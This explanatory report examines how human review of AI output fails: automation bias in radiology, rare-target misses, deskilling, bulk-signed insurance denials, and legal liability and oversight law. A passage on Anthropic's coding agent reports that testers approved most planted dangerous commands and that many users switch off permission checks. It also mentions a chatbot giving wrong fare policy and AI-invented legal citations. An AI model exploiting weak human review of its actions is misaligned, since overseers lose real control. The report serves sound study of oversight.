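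The hospital study had only two coordinators, so its results may partly reflect their habits. Mendel.ai, which makes the AI, funded the study, though Winship Cancer Institute says the company had no role in the design or analysis. ASCO's *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening* discloses that Parikh, who co-led the study, holds stock in the company and has an advisory role there.

*AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal et al., 2025) tested a different division of labor on a similar task. The AI sent only some cases to people and filled in an explanation for each criterion beforehand. Review time for these cases fell from 20 minutes to 43 seconds, and the combined process was more accurate than people or the AI alone. But in 43 seconds, a reviewer can read an explanation but can't search a long record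 for something the AI overlooked.

A hospital can choose a different display for each criterion. For example, it could show the AI's highlights for biomarkers and hide them for performance status. If the AI alone does better on a criterion than people who see its answer, the hospital could let the AI decide that criterion, after confirming the result on its own patients' records.

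## Keeping human review effective

A workflow can require a person to approve every decision and still leave nearly all the judgment to software. Reviewers may accept the software's wrong answers, overlook rare errors, work too fast, or lose the skill they need to disagree.

### Denials signed in bulk

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in bulk. A program called PxDx picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

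Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't use AI. It also said the check happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, although a patient may still get the bill. Even if Cigna is right about the AI, the doctors' role would have been just as empty if a more advanced program had chosen the claims.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They allege that California law required the company to examine each claim individually, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to refile, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026,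 when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). It proposes October 29, 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to argue that they can sue on behalf of all affected patients. A second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, was at a similar stage, and neither case had gone to trial.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

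People blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and people may be more careful with their own code than testers are in a practice environment. Neither point easily explains such a large gap between people and the automated check.

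When the agent proposes a plan for a whole task, though, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans are probably easier to take seriously because they come up less often than permission requests and concern what the user wants done.

### Following a wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology (Dratsch et al., 2023). In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

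| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions probably improved the ratings in the middle column. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and people would soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. A better AI would mislead people less often, but they might trust it more when it was wrong.

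Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 scans either way, but there were too few ratings to show that experts are immune to automation bias.

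Reviewers can also describe a case correctly and then act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents sometimes saw a wrong AI estimate of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the estimate. A hospital that checked only the categories would have missed this.

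Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI output. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 13 cases in which the AI correctly flagged a cancer and the human second reader dismissed it. Training reviewers to distrust the AI would therefore replace some errors with others.

### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images of baggage missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. This is often sensible and reduces false alarms, but it is dangerous when the target is a cancer or a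 weapon.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary screening were found by all six. The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

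A later study with AI, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), found a similar gap. It used 758 old mammograms, half from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers with a specificity of 98%. When three radiologists read the same mammograms as a separate list, sensitivity rose to 81% and specificity fell to 67%.

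A first-pass filter can therefore change how people judge the cases it lets through, because it makes positives more common in their queue. The same effect makes a good AI hard to supervise. If an AI errs on one answer in ten, its reviewer regularly sees that it can be wrong. If a new version errs on one in 200, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but will probably miss a larger share of them.

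### Too little time

An organization can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time. A reviewer with 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If it takes 40 seconds to open the record and find the relevant page, the reviewer can't be checking every case.

Reviewers may also speed up without being told to. When the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study read the list again with AI, the average time per mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The shorter time may not have caused the missed cancers, because the AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its answers shifted the radiologists back toward the way people read in that setting. But a manager who looked only at the time saved would not have seen that the radiologists detected 23 fewer cancers.

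Reviewers seem to miss more dangerous commands as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other permission requests. Many users avoid these requests altogether by switching off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they use it. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite experiments in which forcing people to search longer didn't reduce misses in difficult searches. Delays did help in some simple tasks, where people had been pressing the "nothing here" button out of habit.

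### Losing the skill

People who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for growths. Before their clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI.

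This comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes, such as a heavier workload or different patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last phases were about equal.

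The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Beginners normally improve over two years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. But the Polish study is the closer match for a clinic whose AI breaks down for a day, since the clinic's doctors won't have had time to readjust.

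### Test cases in the queue

The best-studied countermeasure is to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary queue. Airports in many countries do this with software that adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cases also make people better at finding real targets. Students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. They found 75.6% of the real targets when 50 test cases were scattered among 150 real ones, and 68.0% without test cases. In another experiment, all the test cases contained the same letter, and students got no better at finding the other one. This suggests that a platform that plants only spam probably won't help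 its reviewers catch more threats.

Test cases may also make people raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two readers per image with a single reader who got many test cases, keeping the workload the same. On images that resembled tumors, the single readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They were more willing to say "yes" but not clearly better at telling images with targets from images without them. Chen and Howe advise against trying test cases in clinics as a replacement for double reading.

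A few test cases can measure how well people review, but it probably takes many to improve their reviewing. A quarter of the students' cases were tests, which would take up a lot of reviewers' time in a real queue. Evans and colleagues added so few that cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of mammograms. The radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers, and none reported noticing the additions.

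Suppose an organization plants 50 wrong AI answers in a reviewer's queue and the reviewer catches 35:

catch rate = 35 / 50 = 70%

The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 82%. If the AI makes 200 real errors in 10,000 cases and they are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewer would leave about 60 uncorrected, with a range of 36 to 90.

Evans and colleagues' radiologists also caught 35 of 50 cancers, but as a group of 14, so each saw only about four. Someone who caught three of four would have a catch rate of 75%, with a confidence interval from 19% to 99%, which is too wide to judge that person by. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of 70% takes about 320 planted errors, more than a year's worth for one reviewer at five a week. Pooling everyone's results gives a usable figure for the whole process much sooner.

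The organization should plant correct AI answers as well, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. It also has to keep test cases from having real effects, such as sending a letter to a patient who doesn't exist. The AI company TinyFish recommends making test cases look just like real work and planting them continuously, because a one-time test shows only how people perform when they know somebody is watching.

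Reviewers should be told when they miss a test case. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, test cases helped even without feedback, but people who got feedback were more accurate overall. Feedback on every case could backfire when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people became more reluctant to raise an alarm when they were constantly told that "nothing here" was right.

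### Other countermeasures

The evidence for the other common measures is less direct.

| Measure | Why it might work | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on pace and shift length | Tired or hurried people check less | Indirect: Anthropic's testers got worse during long sessions, but forced delays didn't help in difficult searches |
| A required reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Agreeing is no longer the quicker option | Mainly a recommendation |
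| Some cases judged without AI | People practice, and managers can see whether skill is falling | Indirect and mixed: the Polish doctors did some examinations without AI and still got worse at them |
| Rotation between queues | People regularly see more positive cases | Indirect: short bursts of frequent targets helped in experiments |
| Authority to overrule without penalty | Disagreeing doesn't cost the reviewer pay or time | Mainly a recommendation |

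Limiting the number of cases people review is more promising than using a timer that disables the "approve" button for ten seconds. An organization can meet such a limit by no longer asking people to review harmless actions. Anthropic's automated check decides on most commands, but the company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The required reason has to be specific. Chen and Howe cite research in which asking people to confirm their answers didn't reduce misses in difficult searches, so a second "Are you sure?" button probably won't help. A reviewer at an insurer could instead name the line in the patient's record that supports a denial, which requires opening the record. Requiring a reason only for disagreement gives a busy reviewer another motive to agree.

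Cases judged without AI should be selected at random, because reviewers who choose their own may pick easy ones, which would make the results look too good. A short practice session with many positive cases might work as well as rotating reviewers to another queue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe add that the effect fades within a few dozen cases, so one session a month wouldn't be enough.

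Authority to overrule an AI system means little if a reviewer who disagrees with it has to fill in a long form, wait for a supervisor and miss the day's target. An organization can count disputed cases as more work when it sets targets, and avoid punishing reviewers for honest disagreements that turn out to be wrong. It shouldn't reward reviewers simply for overruling the system, because they would start to reject correct answers.

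### What to watch

Many organizations track how often reviewers overrule the AI, but this number can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 AI answers, 40 of which are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers overruled | 36 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Right answers overruled | 4 of 960 | 32 of 960 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |

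A low override rate can mean that the AI is usually right or that reviewers aren't checking its work, and only cases with known answers can show which. The rate is still useful for spotting changes. If it falls from 4% to 1% and an audit sample shows that the AI hasn't improved, the reviewers have probably stopped checking. A rate close to zero is suspicious unless the AI is almost always right.

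Average review time per case can mislead. A reviewer who approves 90 cases in two seconds each and spends five minutes on each of the other ten averages about 32 seconds, which looks reasonable. A better measure is the share of cases a reviewer finishes faster than anyone could open and read the evidence. Software should also record batch approvals, since a reviewer can approve 50 cases with one click without reviewing each one.

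If one reviewer's catch rate is far below everyone else's over many test cases, that reviewer may need training or a lighter load. If nearly everyone's rate is low, as with the 1,053 testers, retraining individuals is unlikely to fix it. The organization then has to give people fewer cases and better evidence, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

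## Assigning responsibility under each design

Several parties can be responsible for the same mistake in different senses. One person may have caused the error, another could have prevented it, a third party may be legally liable, and someone else may get the blame.

Suppose a hospital lets AI clear its lowest-risk mammograms, and a woman with cancer gets a normal result. The error began with the AI's low score for her scan. The manager who chose the score below which scans are cleared could have prevented it by choosing a lower one, and the vendor might have prevented it by training the AI on more scans like hers. If she sues, the hospital will probably have to pay. But if her result letter carries the name of a radiologist who never saw her scan, she may blame that radiologist.

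### Who could have prevented the error

In the example of 10,000 cases with a first-pass filter, the process misses 47 of the 200 positives. The AI discards 20 of these, and readers wrongly reject the other 27. Readers never see the 20, so the manager who set the threshold has to answer for them. Any threshold that saves much work will miss something, so a single miss doesn't prove that the manager chose badly. A fairer test is whether the manager had estimated how many cases the filter would miss and how much harm each miss would do. If an overflowing queue sets the real cut-off, whoever decides how many reviewers to hire is responsible.

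The readers are responsible for the 27 errors only if they had enough time and evidence to avoid them. If the schedule left too little time for a proper check, the person who set it could have prevented more of these errors than the readers could.

Using AI as a second reader leaves a record of its disagreements with people. In Warren and colleagues' breast screening study, arbiters overruled the AI on 48 cancers that it had marked in the right spot. In ordinary practice, each of those patients' files would contain a correct warning that people dismissed. Dismissing a false alarm rarely leads to a lawsuit, so courts mainly see cases in which the dismissed warning was correct.

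With parallel independent judgments, the fixed rule for combining them can itself cause an error. If a platform removes a post only when the reviewer and the AI agree, a threat that the reviewer recognizes and the AI misses stays up. The reviewer was right, so the person who chose the rule has to answer for the result.

People who review flagged outputs are responsible for the ones they approve, and whoever set the flagging threshold is responsible for the outputs that weren't flagged. When an AI drafts a text and a person edits it, whoever signs the text is responsible for all of it, including anything the AI left out or made up, as when lawyers filed citations that an AI had invented.

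Under full automation, no reviewer shares the responsibility, so the organization is responsible for every mistake, though it may recover some of the cost from the vendor. This at least gives the organization a clear reason to test the AI, because it can't later blame a reviewer for missing a mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes arrangements in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over the system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in these arrangements the person protects the technology.

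One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators' instruments were misleading. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

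Elish's account of the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people, shows how official rules can create a crumple zone. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to highly automated planes, lost control. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. Instructions that require doctors to check every result from an AI product have a similar effect, because any wrong result that reaches a patient becomes a doctor's failure to check.

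Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators traced the accidents to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. Elish expects crumple zones mainly just after a widely reported accident in which an operator seems to have had a chance to step in.

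In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Police had concluded that she was streaming a television show on her phone and could have prevented the death. But Uber had also asked her to do something people do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help.

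A few famous accidents can't show how common crumple zones are, and Elish writes about public blame in the US rather than legal liability. In court, the organization often pays. For instance, patients whose claims Cigna's doctors denied in bulk sued the company. But employees who are never found liable can still lose their jobs or reputations.

### Rules that require a human

Many laws require a person to oversee an automated system. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that because everyone assumes they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that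 would otherwise be unacceptable.

One of his examples is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consider a score from a secret commercial formula that estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they received written warnings and didn't treat the score as decisive. The court thus relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard, although it had little evidence that they could tell a bad score from a good one.

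Green also discusses Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in 2020 after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation. That was partly true, but treating the arrest as a detective's mistake makes it easier to keep using the software in the same way.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. People who lose a benefit can tell an official about circumstances the form didn't ask about, and the official can change the decision or explain it. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a Center for Democracy and Technology brief on government AI, calls for involving people in individual decisions and giving benefit recipients a say in how agencies use AI. But it acknowledges that there is little research or guidance on what good oversight looks like in practice.

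The evidence on routine approval mostly supports Green. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and radiologists' ratings became much less accurate when an AI's suggestion was wrong. Green mentions a contrary case from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when the score didn't fit.

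Appeals offer better support for the defenders. Platforms have reversed 30% of the decisions that EU users appealed, or roughly 50 million. AI probably handled some of these appeals, so the reversals can't all be credited to people. But someone who reviews an appeal has advantages over someone who approves every case. The user may add information that the AI lacked, such as that an apparent threat was a joke about football. Errors are also common among appealed cases, so the reviewer isn't looking for something rare.

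An organization that wants people to be able to contest its decisions should assign its best reviewers to appeals, and not assume that quickly approving every case achieves the same thing.

Green proposes making institutions responsible for oversight. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. Companies have no such public process, but they can also require evidence by not counting a reviewer as a safeguard until the reviewer has caught enough planted errors.

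### What mock jurors think

The best experiment on blame in AI-assisted work is *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,334 people judged a hypothetical malpractice case. They were laypeople, as on a real jury, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. The table gives the share who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

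| What the participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it calls normal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

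Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the problem the radiologist missed, but not clearly more leniently when the AI had missed it too. The harsher judgment may be fair, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had more to go on than one who got no warning. But a warning is worth less if the AI often raises false alarms. In the brain case, the AI's effect on blame disappeared when jurors learned that half of its warnings were wrong. In the cancer case, the drop in blame was small enough to be chance.

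A real jury might see many more false alarms than that. In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, about 9% of the safety-net alerts led radiologists to find a cancer. A hospital should know how often its AI's warnings are right, because a jury that learns only that the AI flagged a scan may think the radiologist ignored something obvious.

Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, they are hard to convince that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI's mark points out the abnormality in advance, and some hospitals store these marks permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

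The same team then tested whether the order of reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the answer. In the second version, the radiologist both formed an independent opinion and looked twice, and either could explain the leniency. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses the problem.

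A workflow that reduces blame isn't always better for patients. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output barely used it. If a hospital has doctors record their own reading first to protect them from blame, it should check that they still take the AI's warnings seriously.

Decisions about treatment follow a similar pattern. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the US and Germany about a doctor whose patient got worse after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a cancer drug dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

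When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. German doctors, whose colleagues advise German courts as experts, gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted the advice and those who rejected it got similar ratings. The new US results matched those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenarios with 2,000 US adults.

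These experiments suggest that doctors who worry about lawsuits have a reason to agree with the AI. In breast screening, that could mean more unnecessary callbacks, because radiologists would hesitate to dismiss the AI's false alarms.

But participants in such studies read a short scenario alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case with each other. Bernstein and colleagues also asked only about the radiologist, so their study can't test Elish's idea. That would require letting participants shift some of the blame to the hospital or the vendor. Radiologists are divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome, and 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

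### The law in December 2026

**Automated decisions about people.** Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or a specific law authorizes it. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

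A first-pass filter can fall under this rule even if people read most cases. If software rejects the weakest 30% of loan applications and staff read the rest, the rejected applicants have received an automated decision.

Adding a person doesn't always take a decision outside the rule. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract, but didn't say how strongly. An organization whose staff almost always follow a score should assume that the rule may apply, and keep evidence of what else they considered.

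The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. Organizations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

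**High-risk AI in the EU.** The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules on oversight, but they don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that develop high-risk systems must build them so that overseers can understand the AI's limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, the duties of organizations that use these systems include choosing overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", supporting them, monitoring the system, and keeping its automatic logs for at least six months. An organization that has reason to think a system poses a serious risk must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities.

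Both articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Ordinary content moderation and customer support aren't on the high-risk list.

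*EU AI Act human oversight* describes the Act's rule that two people must separately verify a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. It wouldn't be enough for one person to confirm the match and another to countersign.

The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is harder to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on developers, because the bias also depends on the setting where people use the AI. For example, a warning on the screen won't help a reviewer who has too many cases.

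**Appeals on platforms.** Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on users' complaints, and bars the platform from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers only appeals, so a platform may still remove a post without human review. It also doesn't clearly require a person to read every appeal, because supervision could mean checking a batch of the AI's decisions. Platforms that use AI for most of their review, as Meta plans to, must therefore keep enough staff for appeals in the EU, but how many they need is open to argument.

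**Lawyers' signatures.** A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies under Rule 11, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Rule 26(g) imposes a similar duty on the lawyer who signs a response to a request for documents, and judges can penalize the signer, the client or both for an improper response. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations of Rule 11. A lawyer who uses a first-pass filter doesn't read the documents it discards, so a reasonable inquiry has to mean checking that the filter works.

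In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot that answered customers directly, without a human reviewer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer, and pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

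The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a company that lets AI answer customers would be unwise to expect a better result elsewhere.

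**Vendors.** An EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. People injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but they will still have to show that the system was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that deadline.

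### Giving each responsibility an owner

The law often names only the organization, which then has to divide the work among its staff. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who can change a threshold on a Friday evening. Four roles cover most of what can go wrong:

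| Owner of | Decides | Needs | Answers for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold | Which cases go to a person | Error costs, audit results, a say in staffing | Errors in cases that no person saw |
| The model | Which version and instructions to use, and when to switch the AI off | Test results, notice of the vendor's changes | Faults after an update, and kinds of case the AI can't handle |
| Each decision | The outcome of a single case | The full evidence, enough time, the right to overrule the AI | What a careful person could have caught in that time |
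| Audits | Which cases to recheck | Access to all cases, including unread ones | Telling managers how many errors the process makes |

In a small organization, one person may have several of these roles, but the person responsible for the threshold shouldn't also be responsible for the audits. A manager whose budget depends on automating more cases has a reason not to look for the errors that automation causes.

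Whoever owns the threshold should write down why they chose it. For example, a manager might record that she expects the filter to miss 20 of 200 positives and that a miss costs about $100. If a miss later turns out to cost $1,000, anyone can see which assumption was wrong. Without a record, people may blame the reviewer who happened to be on duty.

A person's authority has to match their task. Zheng and colleagues treat the rights to recommend, approve, stop and escalate as separate, so a job title like "reviewer" doesn't specify which of them a person has. A support agent who notices that the AI is promising refunds to everyone needs the right to pause it immediately, even if only a manager can change its instructions.

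The organization can also make reviewers less afraid to overrule the AI by promising in writing to defend them, and to pay any damages, if they followed the procedure and gave an honest reason for overruling it.

Logs should allow someone to reconstruct what the reviewer knew at the time. "Approved by J. Smith, 14:32" isn't enough. A useful entry contains:

- the evidence on the screen, and any other records the reviewer opened
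- the AI's answer, score and marks exactly as they appeared, with the model version and threshold
- whether the reviewer gave an answer before seeing the AI's
- the first and final answers, the reason for any change, and the time spent

The model version matters because AI systems improve. If someone runs a newer version on an old scan after a patient sues, it may find a cancer that the earlier version missed, and the radiologist will seem to have ignored a warning that never appeared.

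The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for some uses. In breast screening, cancers that a program missed may take two years to appear, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months won't be able to find out what happened. Data protection law also limits how long organizations can keep personal information, so they need to set a retention period for each use and be able to justify it.

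Reviewers should know what the logs record and who can read them. If managers use the logged review times to rank staff, some reviewers will leave easy cases open to look careful, and the logs will no longer show how long they spent checking.

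## Testing a design before launch and auditing it afterwards

An organization can't tell from estimates on paper whether a design will work with real staff and real cases. It can test the design in four steps, giving the design more influence over real cases at each one.

| Step | What the organization does | What it can learn | What it can't learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Runs the AI on past cases and works out what the design would have decided | Rough error rates, coverage and workload | How people would behave, and the truth about cases nobody examined |
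| Silent running | Has the AI judge live cases while its answers stay hidden | Faults in data and software, how many cases the AI flags | How people respond to the AI |
| Randomized share | Sends a random 5%, say, of live cases through the new design | How people behave, and what happens to real cases | Small differences in rare errors |
| Extension | Increases the share in stages and audits the results | Rare faults and slow changes | What the old process would have done, unless some cases stay on it |

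Researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized (HealthDay, 2026).

### Replaying past cases

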